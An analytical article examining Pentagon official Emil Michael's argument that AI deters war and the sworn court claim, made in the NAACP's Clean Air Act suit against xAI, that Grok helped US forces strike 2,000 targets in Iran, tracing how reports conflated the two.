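# Emil Michael on AI and deterrence, and the Pentagon's claim that Grok aided the 2026 strikes on Iran

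## Who said what, and when

Emil Michael is the US under secretary of defense for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. On 25 August 2026, at a Washington event on AI adoption, he said that AI could make American forces more effective and help deter potential enemies. Ten weeks earlier, Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, had told a court in a sworn statement that AI-assisted software helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the war with Iran. He gave part of the credit to Grok, an AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

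At least one widely read report has since put the two statements side by side, and a quick reader could mistake them for one boast by one man. Michael was telling a political audience at a conference what he hoped AI might do in future wars. Stanley was making a factual claim under oath to support the government's side in a lawsuit over a data centre's power supply. The two statements call for different kinds of evidence, so it helps to keep them separate.

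"The Pentagon" here means the US Department of Defense. Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War, under an executive order from President Trump. Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that a formal change needs an act of Congress. In September 2026 Trump issued another order, which told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term doesn't mark a technical milestone, and in Pentagon documents from that autumn "SI" refers to the same tools that "AI" did in August.

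### The terms

Grok is a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and can summarise documents, answer questions and draft plans. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are the same kind of system. Stanley's statement is about the "Grok Gov Model", a version that xAI adapted for US government use.

The Maven Smart System is Palantir software that combines intelligence data, proposes targets and matches weapons to them. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that all the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, use it to analyse intelligence and operations data. A language model can be one of many components in Maven, and Claude filled that role before Grok did. Maven's results therefore don't by themselves show what Grok contributed, and several of the headlines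 below don't distinguish between the two.

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning it informs or recommends a choice that a person then makes. It supports the targeting cycle, the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result, which soldiers and analysts often call the kill chain. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that AI can shorten the kill chain, but that human analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation.

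Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act. A state can do this by convincing the adversary that an attack would fail, which strategists call denial, or that it would bring unacceptable harm in return, which they call punishment. Both depend on the adversary's expectations, so a weapon or software deters only if the other side knows about it and believes in it.

### The two officials and their offices

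Michael is a former Uber executive who now leads the department's work on AI. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* describes that work as part of a policy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 to bring AI into fighting, intelligence and administration. Michael had addressed the link between AI and deterrence before August. At the 2025 Reagan National Defense Forum, a yearly meeting of officials, officers and arms makers, he sat on a panel about AI and competition with China with Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific. The Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025) is the transcript.

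Stanley is an Air Force veteran who had recently worked in the private sector. Hegseth named him chief digital and artificial intelligence officer during a speech at SpaceX's site in Starbase, Texas, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, a report from the Pentagon's news service. In the same speech, Hegseth made Michael the department's single chief technology officer, The Rio Times reported. Soon afterward, in February 2026, Musk merged xAI, the maker of Grok, into SpaceX, another of his companies. This connection proves nothing about Stanley's later testimony, but it may be relevant to readers weighing it.

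Stanley's office, which once reported directly to Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg, is now under Michael's. Feinberg moved it "effective immediately" in a memo he signed on 14 August 2025. In *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'*, Freedberg reported that some former officials worried the change would look like a demotion for AI. A defense official told him it would add no layers of review. By December, Michael had put the wide deployment of AI at the top of his list of critical technologies and oversaw the AI office, the Defense Innovation Unit (which buys commercial technology for the military) and other bodies, according to Nextgov's *More AI tools coming in days or weeks, Pentagon R&D chief says* (2025).

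In the autumn of 2026 the AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. Stanley still runs the office, which includes Maven. He therefore had good reason to know how the software performed in Iran, and also a stake in its looking good. It is less clear who manages Maven day to day. Pentagon spokespersons declined to tell Vincent who the programme's director was, and the office's website now lists only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes.

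Job titles cause some of the confusion between the two men. Journalists who write "the Pentagon's AI chief" generally mean Stanley. Nextgov's headline calls Michael the "R&D chief", and Vincent (2025), in *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale*, calls him the "chief technology officer". But Michael also leads the department's AI work as a whole, so readers can easily pick the wrong official when an article doesn't name the "AI chief". For example, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports that "the Pentagon's top AI officer" rejected calls for a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament". By the usual convention, that officer is Stanley.

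### From February to September 2026

The war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli forces opened a large air and missile campaign against Iran. The United States calls the campaign Operation Epic Fury. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counted more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including Iran's Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, and 13,000 by the end of the first month. The confrontation was still going on when O'Connor wrote in late November, and both officials spoke about AI while it continued.

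The Pentagon was changing its AI suppliers at the same time. At the end of February the government terminated its contracts with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its tools for fully automated strikes or for mass surveillance of Americans. In March the government acknowledged that Anthropic's Claude was still in use in the Iran war. Both facts come from *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP story published by Space War. The timing matters because the most intense bombing came early and Grok came to Maven as a replacement.

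On Monday 15 June the Justice Department filed a brief in the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI over gas turbines at the company's data centre near Memphis. Stanley's sworn declaration accompanied the brief. AFP saw the document the next day, and American, Indian-American and Russian outlets had the story by Wednesday. Iran and the United States were then preparing for two months of peace talks.

Stanley's 96 hours are harder to date. The sentence that reporters quoted from the declaration places them "during Operation Epic Fury" and goes no further. The opening days are the natural guess, given the pace O'Connor records for the first of them. Yet 13,000 targets in a month works out at more than 1,700 in an average four days, so a count of 2,000 would not by itself single out the start of the war. (O'Connor's totals may also include Israeli strikes, which Stanley's would not.)

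Michael spoke on Tuesday 25 August at a policy event that the conservative news outlet Breitbart hosted in Washington. The reports of his deterrence remark are dated 26 August because of time zones. It was still Tuesday evening in Washington when the Russian site Vesti published its story at 03:24 Moscow time and when Sputnik's Chinese service published its own at 07:50 Beijing time.

The two reports show that the remark first appeared in August, not in September as some accounts say. Michael gave an interview to Fox News nearly three weeks later, on 14 September, which may be the source of the mistake. On 8 September, Stanley told the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in Washington about new uses for Maven in logistics and budgeting. The two Pentagon officials made similar arguments for military AI at several events in those weeks, which may explain why accounts have confused dates and speakers.

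### How two statements became one story

The claim about Grok began to change within two days of the filing. AFP and the Washington newspaper The Hill both quoted Stanley's statement that something had "enabled" the American military to use more than 2,000 munitions on "2,000 distinct targets" in 96 hours. Both began the quotation at the verb and supplied the subject themselves. AFP named the Maven Smart System, while *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026), the report in The Hill, named Grok. AFP's reading fits the sentence better, because Stanley goes on to credit the Grok Gov Model separately, for "greatly increased operational efficiency", and would hardly need to introduce Grok again if it were already the subject.

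Headlines went further than the claim. Sunil (2026), in *Pentagon officials say Grok AI was used to fire 2,000 missiles*, turned one official into several and changed "munitions", which also covers bombs, to "missiles". RT's *Musk's Grok AI helped fire 2,000 missiles at Iran* also used "missiles", but in June RT, a Russian state broadcaster, correctly credited the claim to a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief.

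By August, one part of it was being reported without that source. *В Пентагоне уверены, что с помощью ИИ США сможет выиграть битвы* (Aleshin, 2026), published by Vesti, the news site of Russia's state broadcasting company, is mostly about Michael's appearance. According to Aleshin, Michael hoped that a battle could be won before it began, said that the purpose was to use AI for deterrence, and expected AI to help commanders choose the most cost-effective weapons. As background, Aleshin wrote that Pentagon representatives had earlier admitted using Grok for strikes on Iran, and that the model had contributed to the use of more than 2,000 munitions on as many targets within 96 hours.

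That paragraph attributes nothing to Michael, but it doesn't name Stanley either. Because Michael is the only Pentagon official in the article, a reader who didn't already know about the June declaration would have no reason to think of anyone else. The headline also distorts Michael's view by describing the Pentagon as confident that AI will let the United States win battles before they start, when he had only expressed a hope.

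Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, covered the same event without mentioning Grok or Iran. Its *五角大楼：AI或助美军实现“未战先胜”* (2026) reports the remarks about deterrence and weapons and gives the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy as background. Joining the two stories was therefore Vesti's choice and shouldn't be attributed to the Russian state press as a whole.

Michael does not appear to have made the claim about the 2,000 targets. AFP, The Hill and RT all attribute it to Stanley, and neither Vesti nor Sputnik quotes Michael on Grok. Michael oversees the office that Stanley runs, so he has some responsibility for what it tells a court.

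Aleshin cites the Pentagon's official website for the deterrence remark, but Vesti printed it in Russian and Sputnik in Chinese. The two versions have nearly the same meaning, but translating either back into English would produce the translator's wording, which should not appear in quotation marks as Michael's.

The Pentagon has since added Grok to another system, GenAI.mil, which could be confused with Maven. Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the department put versions of Grok and ChatGPT on this general staff platform around 1 September 2026. The platform had opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and an employee might use it to summarise a report or draft a memo. Stanley's June declaration concerned Grok inside Maven, and the September launch is not evidence for or against the claim that Grok aided the strikes.

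## Michael's case that AI makes forces more effective and so deters war

Michael's August remark was brief. The reasoning behind it is scattered over a year of speeches, panels and interviews. Put in order, it comes to four premises:

1. AI turns intelligence into decisions faster than people can without it.
2. As the technology improves, it will help commanders choose the most cost-effective weapon for each task.
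3. A force that decides faster and spends its weapons better wins sooner and more cheaply.
4. An adversary that sees such a force will not start the fight.

Michael argues at length only for the claim that AI speeds up decisions. His claim about weapons is a forecast, though he has described how it might work. He asserts that faster and thriftier forces win sooner. He assumes that an adversary would recognise these advantages and stay out of the fight, though in Aleshin's account of the August event he presents this as a hope and a purpose. His conclusion that AI deters war depends on that assumption, because an enemy that recognises a force as fast and thrifty may still care enough about the stakes to fight.

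### Faster decisions

Michael explained his case at length on 12 June 2026 at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). He began with tasks that take up soldiers' and analysts' time. He said that preparing orders in a conflict takes several weeks and "tons of paper", and he wants to do it in an hour. Analysts have about fifty years of satellite images to search, and he wants software to flag the anomalies so that each analyst becomes ten times more effective.

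He presented both numbers as goals, so they don't measure how much has been gained so far. They show that he expects the gains to come from staff work.

He had talked about analysts in similar terms in May at SOF Week, a gathering of special operations forces in Tampa, Florida. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Asymmetric Edge* (2026), he said the aim was to point analysts to things more likely to be interesting, and that nobody was trying to remove them. He likes to call this enlarging the "human context window". A language model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time, and Michael uses the phrase to mean the amount of information a commander can weigh before deciding.

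His boldest evidence for speed also comes from SOF Week, where he said of Operation Epic Fury, "We compressed years' worth of advancement into two months." He was describing how quickly the department improved and adopted its tools during the war. To judge the tools' effect on the fighting, one would need to know how long the same strikes would have taken without them, and whether the strikes would have gone worse.

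How much faster staff work speeds up an operation also depends on how much of the total time staff work takes. Suppose a strike takes ten hours from detection to impact, including two hours of paperwork. Software that finishes the paperwork instantly still leaves eight hours of flying, refuelling, and waiting for the weather and a commander's approval. If paperwork takes eight of the ten hours, the same software cuts the total to two hours. Michael's example of orders that take weeks suggests he thinks the second case is common, and he may well be right about large operations, but the same may not be true of a single strike on a moving launcher.

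Some developers are also working on that problem. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, Tucker (2026) reported on software built from AI agents, which are programs that carry out a chain of steps with little supervision. He also noted continuing concerns about how much power such agents have and who governs them.

Michael described a much more modest role for AI at the Hudson Institute. "Target lists are developed independently of AI," he told interviewer Dan Patt. Once people have selected a target, he said, AI can help decide when to hit it. A reporter then asked about the use of Claude in Iran and the protection of civilians. Michael said he couldn't discuss how the department was using AI, but spoke of drafting orders for approval, moving supply lines and tracking equipment. He called the department's adoption of AI "very early" and said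 it was using AI to take over "human drudgery".

Three days later the government filed Stanley's declaration, which cited 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Both accounts can be true, since software can help carry out a strike on a target that people chose, but they would give a listener very different ideas of how much AI mattered in Iran.

### Cheaper weapons, better chosen

Michael's most concrete addition in August was a forecast, reported by both Sputnik and Aleshin, that as AI develops, it will steer the military toward the most cost-effective weapons. Maven already matches weapons to targets, so the forecast is plausible, but his emphasis on cost is new.

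At the Hudson Institute, Michael explained part of how AI could make forces more effective. A planner who has selected a target must still consider the weather, the position of American and allied forces, and what else will be happening at the time. Software can process more of this information than a planner can. A better-timed strike might then need fewer aircraft or munitions and carry less risk of hitting friendly forces.

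He also described the weapons that such software might choose from. The Pentagon had recently signed five deals for cruise missiles that cost less than $500,000 each and fly 500 miles, with first deliveries due in 2027. He said an equivalent existing missile costs $2 million. Next he wants an interceptor that is 80 percent as good as the Patriot, the Army's main air-defence missile, at a tenth of the price.

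An expensive missile can be more economical than a cheap one. The average cost of destroying a target is the missile's price divided by the chance that one shot succeeds. Suppose the $500,000 missile succeeds 40 percent of the time and the $2 million missile 90 percent (these odds are invented). The cheap missile then costs $1.25 million per target destroyed, and the expensive one about $2.2 million. If better air defences cut the cheap missile's odds to 20 percent and leave the other's unchanged, the cheap missile's cost per target rises to $2.5 million and the expensive one becomes the better buy.

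Software could make that comparison thousands of times and include factors the simple sum leaves out, such as how many missiles remain in stock and how long replacements take to build. But it needs good estimates of the odds, which come from tests and from checking what earlier strikes destroyed. With wrong estimates, it would make wrong choices just as fast. Much of the saving would also come from building cheaper missiles, because an army that owns only $2 million missiles can't choose a cheaper one, however good its software.

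Michael then moves from cheaper strikes to shorter wars. He said in May that troops equipped with AI could apply force in ways that would shorten "any conflict", according to the Department of War's official account, *Senior DOW Tech Official Says Department AI Use Up*. That is a broad claim. A force may destroy each target at half the price and then attack twice as many, or attack targets whose loss doesn't make the enemy give up. Michael's examples are about the cost of a task, but a war's length also depends on what the enemy is willing to endure.

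### The user numbers

Michael most readily cites the number of people in the department who use AI. By his most recent count, it rose from under 70,000 to about 1.7 million in six to eight months. The official account from May puts the number at about 80,000 before he took the job, nearly a year earlier, and about 1.5 million when he spoke, an increase of 1,775 percent. At the Hudson Institute in June, he again said 80,000 and 1.5 million, but dated the lower figure to December 2025.

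The starting figures and dates are not fully consistent, but the discrepancies are small compared with the growth. Roughly half of a workforce of three to three and a half million began using a new tool within months, a real administrative achievement for an organisation with a reputation for slow buying. Michael explained at Hudson that employees had been unsure where to find AI tools and what the rules allowed, so the department put Google's Gemini on its unclassified network, and people who already used such tools at home began using them at work.

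Because much of the rise came from widening access, the number of users is weak evidence of what they do with the models. Michael's examples were writing a job description and drafting a report to Congress, which he said could take five hours of staff time instead of 200. When Patt asked about errors in the models' output, Michael replied that at this level they were talking about "the average employee", not the troops in Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East.

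Combat effectiveness would have to be measured in combat or in exercises that closely resemble it. The Pentagon could compare units with and without an AI tool on the time from detecting a target to striking it, the munitions used per target destroyed, the number of mistaken strikes and their own losses. These measures would not necessarily change when a personnel office starts using a chatbot. They could also improve greatly even if the number of users did not grow, because the planners who use AI in targeting are a small part of a workforce of millions.

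A better argument for treating the user count as evidence of readiness is that people who use AI for routine work learn what it does well and where it fails, and some of them will later plan operations. The time they save on reports to Congress can also go to other work. But this argument depends on what people have learned, and Michael's training numbers are much smaller than his user count. About 50,000 people, roughly one user in thirty, had signed up for an hour-long course with Google by June, and others were on a waiting list.

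### The January 2026 strategy

In August Michael was speaking for a policy already under way, the AI Acceleration Strategy that Hegseth had announced in January. The Washington Examiner reported that its stated aim is to make the military an "AI-first" force "across all domains". Michael's office summarised the strategy in the Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*, which also includes his instruction that the department match the speed of the private AI industry.

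The strategy's working parts are seven "Pace-Setting Projects". In the memo itself, the Department of War (2026) said it would enable all seven in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. The plan included:

- Swarm Forge, a competition in which combat units and technology companies find, test and scale up new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network, which develops AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions.
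- Work on AI-aided military simulation.
- A project to turn intelligence into new weapons more quickly.
- Project Grant, which GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* lists among the seven and which is explicitly about deterrence.
- GenAI.mil, the general staff platform behind most of the growth in users.

Agent Network is most closely connected to what Michael says about speed. Stanley's office leads it with several regional commands, including those for the Pacific and Latin America. The Pentagon announced its start in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The word "Targeting" in the title fits a little awkwardly with Michael's assurance in June that people draw up the target lists without AI. He might answer that targeting covers much more than choosing targets, as it does in the usual military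 sense.

Alongside the projects, the strategy calls for more computing power, better access to data and more technical staff. Michael said at SOF Week that he wanted several thousand engineers by the end of 2026 through a government programme called Tech Force. He also wants money for an "AI arsenal", his name for a large expansion of the department's computing capacity. Secret work needs data centres with no connection to outside networks, so the department can't simply rent more commercial cloud space.

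Michael's slogan for this, in a Department of War release on the strategy, was "Speed defines victory in the AI era". That makes sense as a rule for an organisation that takes years to buy software, but as a claim about war it is nearly the same as the point he needs to prove.

He has also argued that the strategy's form sets it apart from earlier ones. At Hudson, he said a written strategy is just "an idea on paper", which one administration edits and hands to the next. Patt objected that he had read the previous administration's AI strategy and others before it. Michael then narrowed his complaint, saying that his predecessors had lacked an action plan. It is fair to apply the same test to his own strategy. Its fiscal-year deadline was for getting projects started, and the department can meet that deadline without improving a single military operation.

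### How deterrence entered the argument

Michael's early case for military AI was that it could help troops understand what was happening around them and anticipate an enemy's tactics, and so make better decisions. He made this case in an August 2025 speech, which Vergun (2025) reported in *DOD Official Says AI, Other Innovations Will Transform Future Warfighting*. A year later, he said the purpose was deterrence.

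At the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2025, Admiral Paparo, not Michael, argued that AI deters war, on a panel whose title began with the word "deterrence". In the Reagan Foundation's transcript, he says that AI will let the United States sense threats early, thwart them and impose costs, so that adversaries know they would lose far more from aggression than they could gain. GovCIO Media's report on the panel, *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*, centered on that argument.

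Paparo also gave the fullest reasoning about limiting losses. He said he was confident that his forces would win a conflict but worried about "the bill". He wants to put the right amount of force on the right target while losing as few people and as little equipment, money and time as possible. He also considered what a victory would leave him for the next fight. This helps explain how winning with fewer losses could deter war. If an adversary hopes that Washington will stay out of a war because winning would mean losing too much, reducing those losses removes that hope.

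On the panel, Michael spoke mostly about getting AI into use. He said the department was "vastly" underusing it, and promised to try to do more in eight months than it had done in eight years. When he talked about imposing costs, he was discussing cyberattacks. He said an adversary had used AI agents against a leading American AI company at almost no cost to itself, and that the country would be "sitting ducks" without a change of approach.

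On 8 December he met reporters at the Defense Writers Group (2025), which hosts on-the-record sessions with officials. The news that day was again about getting AI tools to the military. Nextgov reported that tools for logistics, intelligence analysis and combat planning would arrive within days or weeks, and Vincent described a plan to give commercial AI directly to users in the field. At SOF Week the following May, Michael spoke of speeding up decisions, protecting American troops and making them more lethal.

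At Hudson in June, Michael again discussed deterrence in terms of computer networks. The newest AI models are good at finding weaknesses in software, and he said that American laboratories had them first, which gave the country time to repair its own systems. He said it could also strike back, so that "anyone who tries to inflict pain knows that there's a consequence". He compared the result to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

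That is deterrence by punishment. What Michael described in August, a battle won before it begins, is closer to denial. The two need different evidence, because a threat of retaliation works if the enemy believes the United States can hurt it and will choose to, while denial works if the enemy looks at American forces and concludes that its own plan would fail. Michael has given much less detail on denial than he gave on cyberattacks.

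Secrecy makes this harder. In June, Michael wouldn't say how the military was using AI in Iran, and the uses he did describe were office work, which gave adversaries little evidence of greater combat power. Stanley's public claim about 2,000 targets sends a far stronger signal, whether or not it is accurate, but Michael's appearances don't establish whether such a signal deters adversaries.

Asked how the department could escape a "bureaucracy of safety", Michael said the right amount of risk depends on the opponent. He said the United States would use AI "much differently" in a major conflict over Taiwan, and that the recent conflicts had not involved that kind of adversary. If he is right, the war with Iran showed China only part of what it might face. China's planners would have to guess at the rest, and uncertainty can make a government more cautious or more willing to gamble.

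### China and the case against slowing down

China is the most important adversary in Michael's argument. At the Reagan Forum he said the United States was ahead because the four leading AI companies were American and the country had the most advanced chips. He worried that China, though behind, could make AI a national priority and order everyone to follow, combine data sets that American agencies keep apart, put more people on research, and develop its own chips through Huawei. He therefore opposed local rules that would slow American AI companies, which he called "crown jewels".

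Horacio Rozanski, the chief executive of the consulting firm Booz Allen, agreed on the same panel that America had the better models but said China was "going all in" on adoption. He said more developers, including some in Silicon Valley, had built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, than on any other model. Michael's argument about military effectiveness depends on actual use, which is separate from having the best model.

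In June he added that China would use AI more recklessly. He said its leaders have removed many generals for corruption and other reasons, so they "might" let AI replace the judgement of officers they don't trust. A few sentences later he dropped the qualifier and said China was "skipping human judgment". He cited no Chinese system or document as evidence. His guess is plausible, though the same distrust could make Beijing reluctant to hand decisions to a machine.

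These remarks rest on Michael's wider claim that technological dominance now determines economic and military dominance. Some of his own statements complicate that claim. At Hudson he complained that American drones depended on Chinese batteries and brushless motors, and that China had threatened the supply of critical minerals. Better AI models don't quickly fix these weaknesses in mining and manufacturing. He also listed electricity as a Chinese strength, and feared that power shortages and local opposition to data centres would hold America back.

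On 14 September 2026, Michael said that the country in the lead should not accept a treaty that slows it down. If technology decides who dominates, and deterrence depends on staying visibly ahead, then accepting such a treaty would mean giving up the lead that deters war.

Michael was attacking a proposal for an international agreement to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Supporters of such an agreement argue that developers are making systems more capable faster than anyone can learn to test and control them. They want the limit to be mutual because they believe no country or company can safely slow down alone. They also see the technology itself as part of the danger, which the first country to develop it would be the first to face.

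Much of the disagreement is about whether China would comply with a treaty. Michael's objection would be strong if the treaty bound only the United States or if China could secretly break it, because America would then lose its lead. But if both sides could verify compliance, a treaty might preserve that lead by slowing China as well. Leaders have accepted limits on weapons for that reason before. To make his case, Michael has to show that verification would fail or that the United States would gain more from racing than from keeping its current lead.

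Michael said at Hudson that because America has the best AI, it has "a little bit more decision space" to introduce it at a reasonable pace. He also spoke approvingly of a voluntary programme, under an order from President Trump, in which laboratories give the government 30 days to examine new models for their uses in cyberattack and defence.

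## The sworn claim that Grok helped strike 2,000 targets

Michael has offered no measurements from combat to support his case for AI. Stanley told a court that Grok helped strike 2,000 targets, in response to a civil rights organisation's lawsuit to shut down a gas plant in Mississippi. The figure became public because of that lawsuit, which is also why nobody has had to prove it.

### The gas plant in Southaven

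The NAACP, a Black civil rights group, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in federal court in Mississippi on 14 April 2026. The companies had installed 27 gas turbines in Southaven, just south of Memphis, to power Colossus 2, a data centre that supports Grok. According to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026), the NAACP sought penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation. It also sought an order stopping the turbines until xAI had permits.

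The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, requires large industrial polluters to get a permit before they build. In its complaint, the NAACP argued that xAI had avoided a review of which pollution controls it should install by never getting a permit. The Act lets private groups bring such cases, known as citizen suits. Nearly all the penalty money goes to the US Treasury, so a group that wins doesn't profit from the fines.

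xAI says the turbines are mobile and temporary. That matters because Mississippi requires no air permit for mobile generators that run for less than a year, as Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* explains. The NAACP replied that each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). The plant also kept growing, to 33 turbines by early May and 57 by mid-June.

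On 6 May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines while the case continued. Earthjustice, one of the two legal organisations representing the NAACP, estimated in *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* that the 33 turbines could emit 2,508 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. xAI denies that the turbines have caused air quality violations and says it installed them with the state regulator's written approval.

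The request made the case much more urgent for xAI, because a judge could now cut off the power long before deciding whether the company had broken the law. Within a week the federal government told the court that it might step in.

### Why the Justice Department brought up the war

On 15 June the government asked to join the case as a plaintiff, formally on the same side as the NAACP, and then to dismiss it. The Department of Justice explained this unusual move in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). The Clean Air Act gives the United States a right to join any citizen suit. A separate court rule lets a plaintiff drop a case before the defendant has filed an answer, which xAI hadn't done. The department argued that the right to join must include the right to end the case, because the Constitution makes the president responsible for deciding when to enforce federal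 law.

Eight judges of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Mississippi, had already expressed similar doubts in a 2024 decision on a citizen suit against ExxonMobil. They warned that private plaintiffs could usurp the executive's role. Seven colleagues disagreed, partly because the government had supported that suit. The government opposed the Southaven suit, so the earlier disagreement didn't settle the matter.

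The government's main reason for objecting, taken from Stanley's declaration, was that cutting off Grok's power would harm the military. Governor Tate Reeves of Mississippi added a letter about the harm to the state's economy. But the lawyers also wrote that their reasons "do not dictate" whether the court should dismiss the case. They read the rule as giving judges no role in weighing those reasons.

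The government's request for dismissal therefore did not depend on whether Stanley was right about Grok, so the NAACP had little to gain from disputing his figures in its response to the motion.

### What Stanley told the court

In the four-page declaration, Stanley wrote that Grok works inside Maven to support "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". Terrill (2026) observed in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* that Stanley did not elaborate on how operators used Grok in combat.

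Stanley also said that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day with AI on the top-secret network alone. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. He put the daily volume at roughly 1.5 billion words, or up to six million pages. That is heavy use, but he gave the figure as a total for Maven, so it doesn't show how much of the work went to Grok or whether the AI's output changed any decisions.

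He made two claims about how few alternatives the Pentagon has. He said that Grok is one of only four proprietary models advanced enough for national security work, and that xAI is one of just three providers equipped to support critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks. Some reports have combined these claims. The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines*, for example, puts Grok among four models that support operations on classified networks.

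The smaller number supports the government's case better. Stanley said the field would stay small "for the foreseeable future" because a provider needs enormous resources to get its first certification. If one of the three certified suppliers falters, the Pentagon can't quickly bring in a fourth. The Justice Department also quoted a 5 June presidential memorandum that criticised earlier administrations for depending on single vendors. If the Pentagon wants several suppliers, it has a real interest in keeping each of them viable.

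The same numbers show that Grok has rivals. Stanley answered that objection by writing that the Grok Gov Model has features "found in no other frontier AI model" ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced systems). In their memorandum, the government's lawyers follow that phrase with the strikes on Iran as an example. But hitting many targets quickly is a result, and another model with different features might have produced it too.

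Stanley then predicted that if the NAACP won, xAI would lose the turbines and have less capacity to train and develop new versions of Grok. Stanley added that if the Pentagon could not deploy, refine and upgrade the model, its ability to carry out its mission and "keep pace with adversaries" would suffer, as would many tools that its military and civilian staff use.

Each step of that prediction is plausible. The harm would depend on how long xAI went without power and what it could use instead. The company expects to finish a permanent power plant early in 2027, and the state approved permits for it in March 2026. If that schedule holds, xAI might lose months of computing under an injunction, which could still matter because the field moves so fast.

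xAI described a far more drastic outcome in October. It told the Fifth Circuit that under an injunction "the Grok tool would effectively cease to function", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), a report from a website that follows AI lawsuits. In the same brief, xAI said the Southaven facilities also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. That raises the cost of a shutdown, since the military uses those models too. It also suggests that xAI might be able to protect Grok by giving it computing power that now serves competitors, if its contracts allow that.

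### The sentence about the strikes

The news site The Debrief published the fullest version of Stanley's key sentence. He begins by saying that he will "further illustrate the uses of the Grok Gov Model", then writes that "MSS frontier workflows" (MSS is the Maven Smart System) "enabled" US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions on as many targets in 96 hours. He ends by calling this a testament to the greatly increased efficiency that the Grok Gov Model made possible.

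AFP, which named Maven, was therefore closer to the text than The Hill, which named Grok. But AFP's version is still slightly too broad, because Stanley credited only Maven's "frontier workflows", and Maven also includes older kinds of software, such as programs that spot objects in drone video. He probably meant the tasks in Maven that use the most advanced AI models. Those models could include Claude, which the military was still using in March.

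The innocent explanation for The Hill's mistake is that the Justice Department's lawyers had changed the subject of Stanley's sentence to Grok before any reporter saw the documents. In the memorandum they filed with the declaration, they wrote that Grok, "through" the Maven system, had enabled the strikes, and then quoted the rest of the sentence. *Justice department seeks dismissal of Clean Air Act suit against xAI* (Kolodny, 2026) accurately attributed the claim about Grok to the Justice Department.

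The lawyers' wording has some basis. Stanley cites the strikes as an example of Grok's uses and ends the sentence by praising Grok, both of which would be badly misleading if Grok had played no part. A fair reading is that he swore that Grok contributed to an operation that Maven's AI workflows made possible, but did not say how much Grok contributed.

Stanley's sentence could describe very different events. Grok might have helped match a weapon to each of the 2,000 targets, or it might have summarised intelligence reports on a few dozen of them while other models and ordinary software did the rest. In the second case, "made possible" would be a stretch.

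Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about 21 an hour, or roughly one every three minutes. A planning staff would understandably want software to help sustain such a high rate. But Stanley counted munitions that US forces deployed to targets, and didn't say how many targets they destroyed or hit by mistake. The 96 hours are undated, but Terrill placed them in the first four days of the war.

Neither version supports headlines saying that Grok "fired" missiles. In Stanley's sentence, US forces deploy the munitions, and the software enables them to do it. "Fired" suggests that a chatbot controlled the launch, which would be much more alarming. The Debrief printed Stanley's sentence in full but still told its readers that thousands of missiles "were fired by" Grok. It also repeated The Independent's description of the declaration as apparent confirmation that Musk's AI was being used to control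 American weapons. Stanley had confirmed that Grok was used in targeting, which can mean anything from sorting reports to recommending a bomb.

The claim also grew stronger in court. On 12 October xAI told the Fifth Circuit that the American military "relies on Grok for targeting operations" in a continuing conflict, which it didn't name. Eleven days later the government filed a new complaint that again made Grok the subject of the sentence about the 2,000 targets, as Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports. The government's lawyers had written in June that the data centre's power supply was for AI innovation that "supports" military operations, but in October they wrote that the innovation was "essential" to those operations.

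### How far to trust it

Stanley's claim that Grok was running in Maven and that people used it in targeting is credible. His office manages the system, he was under oath, and many colleagues could have contradicted him. The number of targets is also believable, because it fits the pace of the campaign as O'Connor reported it, and the military has good reasons to keep an accurate count of the munitions it uses.

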